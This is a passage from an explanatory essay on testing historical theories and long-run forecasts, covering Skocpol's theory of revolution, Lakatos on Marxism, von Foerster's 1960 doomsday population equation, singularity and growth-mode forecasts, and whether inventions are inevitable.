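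The reasoning follows two methods that Mill described in the nineteenth century. In the Method of Agreement, the researcher looks for the one factor shared by several otherwise different cases with the same outcome. In the Method of Difference, the researcher compares a case that has the outcome with a very similar one that lacks it, and looks for the factor that only the first case has. Skocpol and Somers think the Method of Difference is more powerful but admit that sufficiently similar cases are rare in history. Marion Levy and Frances Moulder both used it to explain why Japan industrialised before China, and reached contradictory conclusions. China and Japan differ in so many ways that two historians can each find a crucial difference.

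### One theory of revolution, and an attempt to test it

Skocpol had used both methods in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), which asks why France, Russia and China had revolutions that transformed their societies from below. Her explanation has three main steps:

1. A military threat from abroad drives state officials to attempt reforms.
2. A dominant class with its own wealth and a share of political power resists the reforms, and the elite splits.
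3. Peasants rebel if their villages are united and free from the landlords' daily supervision.

She supported the second and third steps with negative cases. Prussia around 1800 and Japan in the late nineteenth century faced threats at least as serious as France's, but their upper classes could not block reform and the elites held together. In England in the 1640s and Germany in 1848 the elites did split, but the villages had too little independence to take advantage of the split. These comparisons could have contradicted her argument. If English villages had been as independent as French ones, she would have had to explain why a revolutionary situation there produced no peasant revolution.

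Russia fits the theory less neatly. Its nobles were also too weak to obstruct the state, and the elite survived defeat in the Crimean War intact. Skocpol attributes its later collapse to the much greater strain of the First World War. This explanation is believable, but it adds a second way to satisfy step two, which makes the theory harder to contradict.

Geddes pointed out that Skocpol had no negative cases for the first step, the foreign threat. France in the 1780s was arguably the most powerful country in the world and certainly less threatened than its neighbours. Many countries have faced worse threats without a revolution. To find out whether threats matter, Geddes looked for countries that met Skocpol's other conditions, so that only the threat varied. She chose nine Latin American countries with powerful landowners or mine owners and largely self-governing villages: Mexico, Guatemala,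 El Salvador, Honduras, Nicaragua, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia and Paraguay. She counted a country as threatened only if it had lost a war and been invaded or lost territory, and she allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow.

| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Defeated, and invaded or lost territory | 1: Bolivia (defeat in 1935, revolution in 1952) | 7: Peru (1839, 1883), Bolivia (1839, 1883, 1903), Mexico (1848), Paraguay (1869) |
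| No such defeat in the previous 20 years | 2: Mexico (1910), Nicaragua (1979) | All other periods |

One case fits Skocpol's theory, and in seven others a severe threat led to no revolution. Geddes concluded that Skocpol would have reached different conclusions from a broader set of cases, though she did not call this a definitive refutation. A looser definition of threat might make Mexico and Nicaragua fit the theory, but she thought it would also add dozens of cases that do not fit. The seven existing failures are not fully independent, because Peru and Bolivia were defeated together in two wars, which ended in 1839 and 1883, so the seven defeats come from five wars.

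How damaging the failures are depends on whether Skocpol meant that threats always lead to revolution under the right conditions, or only that they make it more likely. The sociologist Stanley Lieberson objected in 1991 that scholars who draw causal conclusions from a handful of cases have to assume that a cause always produces its effect under the right conditions. In his example, two drunk drivers go through a red light. One hits a car coming from the right, and the other meets no traffic and gets home safely. The Method of Difference rules out drink and the red light as causes of the accident, because they were present both times, and leaves the other car as the only cause. A researcher who studied thousands of journeys would see that drunk drivers crash more often, but with only two journeys the method gives the wrong answer.

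In *Can One or a Few Cases Yield Theoretical Gains?*, Rueschemeyer (2014) calls having many possible causes but few comparable cases the "small-N problem". Ten factors, each present or absent, can combine in 1,024 ways, but Skocpol had only three revolutions and four main contrasts. Lieberson's objection is strong against treating such a comparison as proof of a cause, but weaker against using one to refute a claim that allows no exceptions, as Moore does with Indian peasants.

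If Skocpol's claim is about likelihood, Geddes's table should be read as a comparison of rates. Jasjeet Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, takes this principle from Mill's remarks on English weather. Westerly winds blow there about twice as often as easterly ones, so we would expect it to rain about twice as often with a west wind even if the wind made no difference. To find out whether it does, we have to compare the rate of rain under each wind. In the same way, we can conclude little from the number of threatened countries without revolutions until we compare their rate of revolution with the rate among unthreatened countries.

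Among the threatened cases, 1 in 8 had a revolution. To estimate the rate among unthreatened cases, Sekhon counted every twenty years without a defeat or a revolution as one case. Using only the four countries that appear nowhere else in the table, he got about 34 such cases, and adding the two unthreatened revolutions gives a rate of about 1 in 18. Using all nine countries, the rate is about 1 in 34. Revolutions were therefore more frequent after defeats, so the figures that Geddes used against Skocpol slightly support Skocpol's argument.

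The counts are very weak evidence that threats make revolutions more likely, because chance could easily produce the same result. The smaller count has 8 threatened periods and 36 unthreatened ones. If threats made no difference and the three revolutions fell at random among these 44 periods, at least one would fall in a threatened period about 46 per cent of the time. With all nine countries, the figure is about 28 per cent. Sekhon also warns that weak states may be more likely both to be attacked and to have revolutions, so the two could occur together without one causing the other.

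A defender of Skocpol could also answer that the test used the wrong countries. Her book was about large agrarian states that had never been colonies, and she warned against applying its argument mechanically elsewhere. All nine of Geddes's countries had been Spanish colonies. Skocpol and Somers say more generally that causal arguments built from particular cases do not readily extend to others, just as a map of North America doesn't help a pilot over another continent. This is a fair defence of the book as history. But the narrower a theory's scope, the fewer cases there are to test it on, and a theory that covers only the revolutions it was built from can't be used to forecast the next one.

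### Predicting new facts

The philosopher Imre Lakatos approached the problem by looking at how theories change over time. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, he argues that scientists rarely drop a theory because a fact contradicts it. They keep a "hard core" of principles and adjust the auxiliary hypotheses around it. Newton's theory did not properly explain the moon's motion when he published it, yet physicists were right not to give it up.

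Lakatos judges a research programme by whether it predicts surprising new facts. If it does, he calls it progressive. In a degenerating programme, theorists only adjust the theory to known facts. His main example of success is Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return. Lakatos exaggerates when he says that Halley calculated the time of its return to the minute, but Halley did name the year, 1758. An astronomer sighted the comet on Christmas night of that year, nearly seventeen years after Halley's death.

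This agrees with the arithmetic of the five occupations. Few people who rejected Newton's theory would have expected that comet in that year, so its arrival was much more likely if the theory was true. But if theorists revise a theory after every surprise, the current version will fit the record whatever has happened, so the fit is no evidence for it.

Repairing a theory after a failed prediction is legitimate when the repair can itself be tested. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where the planet should be. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by a planet closer to the sun. This repair also gave astronomers a place to look, but nobody ever found the planet.

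Lakatos accused Marxists of repairing their theory in ways that predicted nothing new. He said they had predicted that the working class would become poorer in absolute terms, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society, that socialist societies would have no revolutions, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest. All four predictions failed. Marxists then explained rising wages by imperialism, and found other explanations for the revolution in industrially backward Russia, the Hungarian uprising and the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing. Kautsky made an early repair of this kind when he answered Bernstein's income figures by arguing that misery could grow relative to the capitalists' wealth.

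Marxists have replied on Lakatos's own terms, as the Berkeley sociologist Michael Burawoy did in a 1990 article that a Brazilian journal has translated as *Marxism as Science* (2025). Burawoy thought highly of Trotsky, who wrote in 1906, eleven years before the Bolsheviks took power, that workers might come to power in a backward country sooner than in an advanced one. Lakatos was therefore wrong to treat the Marxist explanation of 1917 as invented afterwards. But Trotsky also wrote that Russian workers could not stay in power without support from revolutions in the West. No lasting Western revolution came, and the Bolsheviks held on for seven decades. Trotsky's followers could answer that a bureaucracy had replaced the workers, but that is another explanation made after the event.

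The encyclopedia article *Imre Lakatos* quotes another reply, that the Marxist theory of colonial exploitation brought "a wealth of novel predictions", including the rise of monopolies. This is less convincing, because Lenin published the best-known version of the theory in 1917, six years after the United States Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil. Marx's own forecast that production would shift to larger firms is a better example, because the German censuses bore it out. Lakatos's assertion that Marxism had never successfully predicted a new fact is therefore too sweeping. But neither Trotsky's success nor Marx's concerns the predicted endpoint, since someone could expect large firms and a Russian revolution without expecting common ownership to replace capitalism everywhere.

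Lakatos set no deadline for a research programme to succeed. He thought a new one might need decades to produce results, and that it was not dishonest to stay with a degenerating one and try to improve it. This is sensible advice for scientists, who can keep looking for new predictions, but it also lets supporters of an undated forecast wait indefinitely. Other people can reasonably ask what the theory has predicted in the meantime.

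### What an illustration is good for

Geddes thought cases chosen for their outcomes were still worth studying, because they are ideal for finding out in detail how something comes about and for suggesting causes that nobody had considered. The Bolivian revolution is worth reading about for this reason, even though one success among eight defeats proves very little.

Bolivia lost the Chaco War to Paraguay in 1935, and the defeat discredited the politicians who had led the country into it. Army officers took power the next year. They nationalised Standard Oil's local holdings and tried to make the large tin companies hand over their foreign earnings, but the companies resisted. A new nationalist party formed in the years that followed and took power in 1952 with the help of armed miners. Peasants then seized estates, and the government passed a land reform in 1953. Readers who found Skocpol's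 three steps abstract can see here what each might look like. Unlike the table, the story also raises the question of whether a state has to attempt reform for a defeat to matter. A researcher could study that question in Peru after 1883 or Paraguay after 1869.

An illustration can also show that something is possible, no matter how the forecaster found it. Japan was a single, unusual case, but by the early twentieth century it had shown that a country outside Europe and its settler offshoots could industrialise. Its success was much weaker evidence about whether India or China would do the same.

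The same case can't both suggest a claim and test it. If a historian reads about Bolivia and concludes that defeat leads to revolution when a government tries to tax the rich, Bolivia will fit that conclusion because the conclusion was based on it. The test has to come from another country, preferably one whose history the historian hasn't read yet.

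## What happens when a long historical trend is extended to infinity?

Skocpol had three revolutions to explain and could not produce a fourth to test her explanation. People who forecast from a long trend have one advantage over her, because they can check their forecast against a new figure every year. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population estimates, extended it forwards, and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date mathematicians would call a finite-time singularity. That day has now passed, and Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, quotes a UN estimate of about 8.3 billion people for this year.

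### Three growth curves

The simplest models of population start from one equation. If *N* is the number of people and *a* is the yearly growth rate (births minus deaths, per person), then

people added per year = *a* × *N*.

The shape of the curve depends on what happens to *a* as *N* rises.

If *a* stays the same, growth is exponential, and the population doubles at fixed intervals. At 2 per cent a year it doubles about every 35 years, whether it starts from a thousand or a billion. The curve becomes very steep, but the population is finite on every date.

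If *a* falls as *N* rises, because crowded creatures compete for food, the population grows along an S-shaped curve. The simplest version is the logistic curve, in which *a* falls in a straight line as *N* rises, and the population levels off when *a* reaches zero. Biologists had found that this curve fitted the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

If a population's percentage growth rate rises as the population rises, growth is hyperbolic. Suppose the rate is proportional to the population, and the first doubling takes 100 years. The rate has then doubled too, so the next doubling takes 50 years, and the one after that takes 25. Since 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200, infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years.

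These curves eventually diverge widely, but they can look alike for a long time. The table shows three populations that all start at 100 and initially grow at 2 per cent a year. The S-shaped one has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | S-shaped | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 122 | 125 |
| 20 | 148 | 149 | 167 |
| 40 | 213 | 223 | 500 |
| 49 | 248 | 266 | 5,000 |
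| 100 | 506 | 739 | infinite since year 50 |
| 200 | 904 | 5,460 | |

After ten years, the exponential, the hyperbola and the S-shaped curve are too close together to distinguish using a census with an error of 3 per cent. After forty years, the hyperbola is clearly distinguishable, but the S-shaped curve is still only about 4 per cent below the exponential, even though the S-shaped curve will level off at 1,000 and the exponential will grow without limit.

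A longer record can rule out some curves. If doubling times have been getting shorter for centuries, for example, growth has not been a simple exponential. But a population can follow a hyperbola for centuries and then level off towards a ceiling, and the data from before the change may contain no sign of it.

### The equation of 1960

Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot argued that people differ from fruit flies because they can communicate. Creatures that can't communicate compete with one another, but people can form coalitions, until all of humanity is playing a game against a single opponent, nature. A larger population might then develop better technology and grow faster.

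They expressed this by making the growth rate proportional to *N*<sup>1/*k*</sup>, where *k* is a constant to be found from the data. Solving the equation gives

*N* = *K* ÷ (*t*<sub>0</sub> − *t*)<sup>*k*</sup>,

where *t* is the date, *K* sets the scale, and *t*<sub>0</sub> is the date on which the population becomes infinite. The authors called it "doomsday".

To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They left out figures that seemed to repeat one another, to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The best fit had *K* = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup>, *k* = 0.990 and *t*<sub>0</sub> = 2026.87, give or take 5.50 years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent.

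The yearly growth rate is *k*, or 0.99, divided by the number of years left. Because *k* is so close to 1, the population doubles in about half the time left. In 1960, with almost 67 years to go, the curve implied growth of 1.5 per cent a year and a doubling in about 34 years.

Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne, given their equation and the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Doomsday hadn't happened by 1960, so they could only compare these imaginary predictions with the date from their own later fit. Charlemagne would also have needed the equation, which they chose after seeing how the next eleven centuries turned out.

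They also extended the curve backwards. It reaches a population of one, a lone "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, whereas the highest estimate they cited for the age of the universe was 24 billion years. They explained that their assumption about communication loses its meaning in the remote past. So they knew that the formula held only under certain conditions and gave absurd answers when extended far enough beyond them.

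The 5.50-year margin on the date is also less reassuring than it looks, because it assumes that the curve has the right form and that the population estimates are sound. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the constants by hand, and suggests that a doomsday around 2100 with *k* = 1.17 also fits reasonably well. The 1960 curve puts the population at the start of the Christian era at about 95 million, while modern estimates for AD 1 compiled by the US Census Bureau range from 170 to 400 million.

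### How seriously the authors meant it

TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) explained that von Foerster was using the equation as an attention-getting way to show that any population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble. He did not expect an infinite population. The day of the month, von Foerster's birthday, was also a joke, according to the population biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026). The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* points out, but the margin was five and a half years either way, so the choice of a day could only be for show.

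The historian Alan MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, searched von Foerster's papers to learn whether he had intended a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria and never stepped out of character in public. An early plan for the paper had humanity "choke" to death, but the authors changed this to the funnier "squeezed". When *Science* sent him a letter about the article, he took it for criticism and wrote a withering reply, which he had to revise quickly after learning that the letter was itself a joke.

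"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" ends by seriously proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the world's population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a temperature. For the population to stay constant, the birth rate has to equal one divided by the average length of life. If people live for 50 years on average, there must be 20 births a year per thousand people. According to the paper, this meant roughly halving the 1960 birth rate, to a little over two children per family.

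They were vague about how to do it. They listed legislation and heavy taxes on larger families among suggestions others had made, and TIME reported that von Foerster, who had three children, considered such taxes comparatively painless. But MacEachern also found von Foerster's reply to a woman in Nova Scotia who had written to him about unwanted pregnancies and asked him to help change the law so that women could have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster wrote that he agreed wholeheartedly.

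### What the population did

The table compares the 1960 equation with the UN's estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | 1960 curve | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years, the world's population exceeded the equation's prediction. Readers of *Science* followed the comparison in letters to the journal. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1975 letter by James Serrin, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and Umpleby's own 1987 letter, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", whose title was correct about the total population.

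The growth rate fell below what the curve required while the total was still ahead of it. To stay on the curve, the rate had to keep rising, from about 1.5 per cent a year in 1963 to 1.9 in 1975, 2.5 in 1987 and 3.7 in 2000. IBTimes UK reports that the actual rate peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963. It then fell, and by the mid-1970s it was no higher than the curve required. By 1987 it was about 1.8 per cent. The total stayed ahead only because the rapid growth of the 1960s had built up a lead, which shrank from 13 per cent in 1975 to 8 per cent in 1987.

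World population fell behind the model's schedule in the mid-1990s. The mathematician Brad Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that it was still ahead at the halfway point in 1994. When he added the data collected since 1960, they no longer supported the model. He proposed S-shaped curves instead, whose ceiling can be estimated from the data. But these curves have five adjustable constants, enough to match a wide range of histories.

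The world's population could not have followed the 1960 curve to the end. Women aged 15 to 49 make up about a quarter of the population. If every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25 per cent a year. The curve passes that rate at the end of 2022, four years before it ends. The trend was therefore certain to break. The useful question was what would break it, and the equation could not help answer that. In 1960, famine, war and smaller families were all possible causes.

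Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is a fair criticism of the equation, in which a bigger population always grows faster, but less fair to the paper, which ends by recommending that people have fewer children. Pielke stresses that the paper claimed only that the population would approach infinity *if* it kept growing as it had for two millennia. In his view, the paper really demonstrated that the trend could not last another century.

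The birth rate has since fallen by about as much as they wanted. It is now slightly less than half the 1960 rate, according to MacEachern, quoted in Tribune Online's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026). Most of the decline happened without anything like a peoplo-stat, as couples in one country after another decided to have fewer children. Governments that tried to control births by force, such as India's in the mid-1970s and China's under the one-child policy, imposed what Pielke calls enormous human costs.

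It is hard to say whether the warning made any difference. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) describes a "Doomsday Conference" held in Vienna on the predicted day, where researchers debated whether predicting catastrophe helps to prevent it or makes matters worse. In this case, the growth rate peaked only three years after the paper came out, much too soon for a magazine sensation to have changed how many children people had worldwide.

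Pielke also judges the forecast by whether a government could have used it. He and his colleagues had earlier concluded that predictions are most useful when people know how accurate similar predictions have been and can compare many of them with what happened. Weather forecasts meet this standard. In 1960 nobody had experience with 66-year population forecasts, so nobody could judge whether an average error of 7 per cent against past estimates was good or bad. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) reports that the demographer Peter McDonald thinks fertility is difficult to predict more than about ten years ahead.

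### Adams and the square root of history

In the 1960 model, more people develop better technology, and better technology supports more people. Better technology stopped leading to more people when fertility fell in countries that could easily have fed more children. The blogger Scott Alexander argues, in an essay carried by the SSC Podcast (2019), that this cancelled a singularity that had been on course until then. Anyone who still expects a singularity needs a quantity that can drive its own growth without rising birth rates, usually technology.

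Henry Adams tried this half a century before von Foerster. He calculated his date of 2025 in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, an essay he wrote in 1909. He divided history into phases and supposed that each lasts for the square root of the length of the one before.

He dated what he called the Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900, a span of 300 years. An Electric Phase would then last √300, or about 17 years, until 1917. After that, an Ethereal Phase would last about four years and bring human thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. He got the later date by extending the Mechanical Phase another hundred years, to 2000. The next two phases would then last √400 = 20 years and √20 ≈ 4.5 years, ending in about 2025.

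Apart from the arbitrary phases, the calculation is mathematically flawed because its result depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the Electric Phase would last 60 months, or five years, instead of seventeen. The phase after it would last about eight months. If Adams had counted in months, he would have calculated that thought reached its limit in 1905, four years before he wrote the essay. Von Foerster's equation doesn't have this problem, since the fit gives the same date in months as in years.

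### Kurzweil's exponential and Modis's ceiling

Ray Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-shaped curves, growing exponentially and then leveling off. But in his account, as Fisher and Severini describe it, each new technology builds on the last and climbs more steeply. Computing, for example, moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits. This "cascade of S-curves" adds up to exponential growth overall, which Kurzweil calls the Law of Accelerating Returns. He extends it back to the formation of the first chemical structures after the Big Bang.

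An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so Kurzweil's Singularity is not a singularity in von Foerster's sense. He chose 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005, when he was writing. A critic could accept the whole curve and still ask why the threshold should be a billion times rather than a thousand or a trillion.

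His best-known figure shows how much depends on what the curve measures. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the current rate. The sum is easy to reproduce. If the rate doubles every decade and the first decade already runs at twice the current rate, the century contains

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress.

The arithmetic is correct, but there is no agreed unit of progress. Engineers can count the transistors on a chip, and that number doubled about every two years for decades. It doesn't follow that medicine or transport improved at the same rate.

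For the longer history, Kurzweil relied on lists of milestones such as the first cells, the first tools and the computer. One list came from Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster who became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics. On these lists, the gaps between milestones shrink towards the present. But people know recent events in more detail and care about them more, so the gaps on almost any list will shrink this way, whether or not change is speeding up.

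Modis objected that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of an S-shaped curve for an exponential. He argued that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever and that a cascade of S-curves eventually forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. He also criticised Kurzweil for writing about the "knee" of the curve, the point where growth supposedly turns explosive. An exponential has no such point. If progress doubles every decade, people in any decade will see a nearly flat past and a steep rise ahead, so someone in 1900 could have made the same claim as someone in 2000.

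The point about the knee is correct, and the point about ceilings probably is too, since any physical process eventually runs out of something. But it doesn't tell us where the ceiling is. Modis tried to locate one in a 2005 article, *The End of the Internet Rush*, by fitting S-shaped curves to the number of internet users, and concluded that the rapid growth was almost over. About one person in six was online then. The International Telecommunication Union now puts the figure at nearly three in four.

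In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the American censuses from 1790 to 1910. The curve matched the census figures very closely and levelled off at about 197 million people. The United States passed that number in the late 1960s and now has about 340 million. Estimating a population ceiling before growth has clearly begun to slow has the same weakness as predicting a doomsday date, because small errors in the early figures, or a later change in conditions, can greatly change the result.

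### Growth modes and the ancient data

In a 2000 paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson used estimates of world output, the total value of everything people produce, going back two million years. He fitted them with three periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. In a smooth hyperbola, growth would instead speed up a little every year.

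| Mode | Time for world output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

If another growth mode followed with a similar speed-up, the world economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change within the next century. The suggestion is weak because the pattern rests on only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Two transitions can't show that a third is coming, and they provide very little evidence of how large it would be.

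The 6.3-year doubling time for industry also comes from the fitted curve, and the world economy has not yet grown that fast. Even in the 1960s, the fastest decade on record, output took about 14 years to double. If industry's doubling time is set at 15 years instead, the speed-up from farming to industry is only about 60-fold, and a third transition between the first two in size would bring a doubling time of three weeks to three months. That growth would still be astonishingly fast, but a small change in how the last mode is measured has changed the forecast severalfold.

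In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, revisited hyperbolic growth in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. He fitted a model to world output since 10,000 BC and added random shocks whose effects could persist. The shocks make the model produce a range of possible futures with probabilities, instead of von Foerster's single path. In the median future, output becomes infinite in 2047.

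Roodman did not believe output would become infinite, just as von Foerster did not believe population would. He took the result as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable and that, if the old pattern continued, some kind of economic explosion could follow, most plausibly through AI. He also showed that growth can turn into collapse when the model includes natural resources that production uses up. The same kind of feedback can therefore lead to explosion or collapse, depending on which conditions the modeller includes.

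Later the same year, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel asked whether the data could support such a curve. He found very little evidence that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century. Growth certainly accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he argued that the figures for the thousands of years before that are too unreliable to show how growth depended on the economy's size.

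Historians infer ancient populations from scattered settlements, tax lists and guesses about how many people the land could feed. Estimates for 10,000 BC range from 1 million to 10 million people. Output is even harder to estimate because it also requires a guess about income per person. If a scholar fills a gap by assuming smooth growth between two dates, a smooth curve later fitted to the result will partly reflect that assumption. The data also make it hard to distinguish Roodman's hyperbola from Hanson's modes, because a series of exponentials, each faster than the last, looks much like a hyperbola at low resolution.

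Garfinkel's criticism does not undermine the broad acceleration. If the population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 200 million in AD 1, its average growth rate was about 0.04 per cent a year. Any other serious estimate of either population also gives a rate far below 1 per cent. But the evidence can't show whether the growth rate rose continuously with population, which a forecaster needs to know before extending the curve to infinity.

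Some evidence for the feedback doesn't depend on ancient world totals. The economist Michael Kremer pointed out in 1993 that rising seas at the end of the last ice age had cut several populations off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By about 1500, the combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out.

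This comparison could have come out differently, so it is a real test. But it has only five cases, and they differed in more than size, since Eurasia also had more plants and animals suitable for farming. Even if Kremer was right that more people produce more ideas, his evidence can't show whether the feedback will continue after families become smaller.

A forecast that output will become infinite in 2047 can be checked before then against actual growth rates. On the simplest hyperbola, with *k* = 1, the yearly growth rate is one divided by the years remaining, so output should be growing by about 5 per cent a year now and 10 per cent by 2037. World output has recently been growing by about 3 per cent a year, more slowly than in the 1960s.

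## Does the history of invention show that technologies are inevitable?

Growth curves like Roodman's forecast how much people will produce, but not which machines they will build. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue from history that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now. They compare civilisation to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley below. The valley floor represents an economy in which machines do virtually every job.

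The three men founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. Their commercial interest is a reason to look closely at their choice of cases, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Some of these cases are simultaneous inventions. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also point to isolated civilisations that arrived at similar technologies, and to governments that tried and failed to hold back a useful technology. They conclude that people can at most postpone full automation.

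### Ogburn, Merton and Heilbroner

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, an article listing 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They thought that talented people are always available and that the existing culture supplies the parts, so once there were boats and steam engines, someone was bound to build a steamboat. The psychologist Floyd Allport, in his 1924 critique *Social Change*, wrote that their view made culture the "mother of invention".

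The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. According to the historian Brooke, Merton regarded these as forestalled multiples, which someone else would have made if the first discoverer had not published. Alfred Russel Wallace, for example, was close behind Charles Darwin.

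Merton's best evidence was the case of the physicist Henry Cavendish, who left many of his results unpublished. Other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing about his. This is close to an experiment in removing the first discoverer, although it concerns only one man's work. Merton also saw a difficulty. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes him calling his hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". No discovery can count against it, because a discovery made by two people is a multiple and one made by a single person is a forestalled multiple.

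The economist Robert Heilbroner argued in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) that the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill, and that technology advances along "one and only one grand avenue". As evidence, he cited simultaneous invention and the absence of sudden leaps. For example, nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. He also thought many scientists could predict the general capabilities of technology 25 or even 50 years ahead, and he mentioned the coming of "the automatic factory".

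Heilbroner's explanation of the sequence is convincing. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one required engineers who could cast large iron cylinders accurately, and whole industries that could supply them. A machine can't be built before its prerequisites exist, but people won't necessarily build it once they do. Heilbroner said that his evidence was not a proof, and he limited his claim to societies interested in developing productive technology, a condition that Barnett and colleagues leave out.

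### Counting the discoveries that nobody made

To find out whether multiples are the normal pattern, we would need to know how many possible discoveries one person made and how many nobody made. The lists contain neither. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to estimate them. Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people, each of whom reaches for one apple at random. Several people will reach for some of the apples, and nobody will reach for others. If the average number of discoverers per possible discovery is *μ*, the Poisson distribution gives

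chance of exactly *n* discoverers = *μ*<sup>*n*</sup> × *e*<sup>−*μ*</sup> ÷ *n*!

where *e* is about 2.718 and *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* (with 0! equal to 1). With an average of one, the chance that nobody makes a given discovery is 1 ÷ 2.718, or about 37 per cent. The table compares the model with the 264 multiples Merton had collected.

| Number of discoverers | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's list |
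|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | – |
| 1 | 368 | – |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The model fits most of Merton's cases well, but it doesn't support his conclusion. In the model, single discoveries outnumber multiples by 368 to 264, and more than a third of the possible discoveries remain unmade at the end of the period. In the late 1970s the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton fitted the model to a longer list and estimated an average of about 0.8 discoverers per possible discovery. At that average, 45 per cent of possible discoveries are not made, 36 per cent are made by one person, and 19 per cent are multiples.

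A defender of inevitability can reply that people keep searching. If another 1,000 people reach into the tree, they will miss about 37 per cent of the remaining apples, and after five such rounds fewer than 1 per cent will be left. Taken at face value, Price's model implies that people will eventually find almost everything.

But this assumes that people are blindfolded and so equally likely to reach for any apple. Suppose instead that half the possible discoveries each attract an average of 1.9 people per round, and the other half only 0.1 because they are harder or less rewarding. The overall average is still one. After five rounds, people have made nearly all the discoveries in the attractive half, but 30 per cent of all possible discoveries have still not been made.

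The evidence favours the view that some discoveries are more attractive than others. Merton's list has eleven discoveries with six or more discoverers, while the model that treats all discoveries as equally attractive predicts about one. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same long tail of discoveries with many discoverers in Merton's list, in Simonton's largest list of 1,434 multiples, in records of protein structures, and in a set of 12,564 influential papers, where they counted papers as multiples if they had displaced the same earlier work. The long tail also means that we can't rely on Price's figure of 37 per cent for unmade discoveries, because the number left unmade depends on how many unattractive ones there are.

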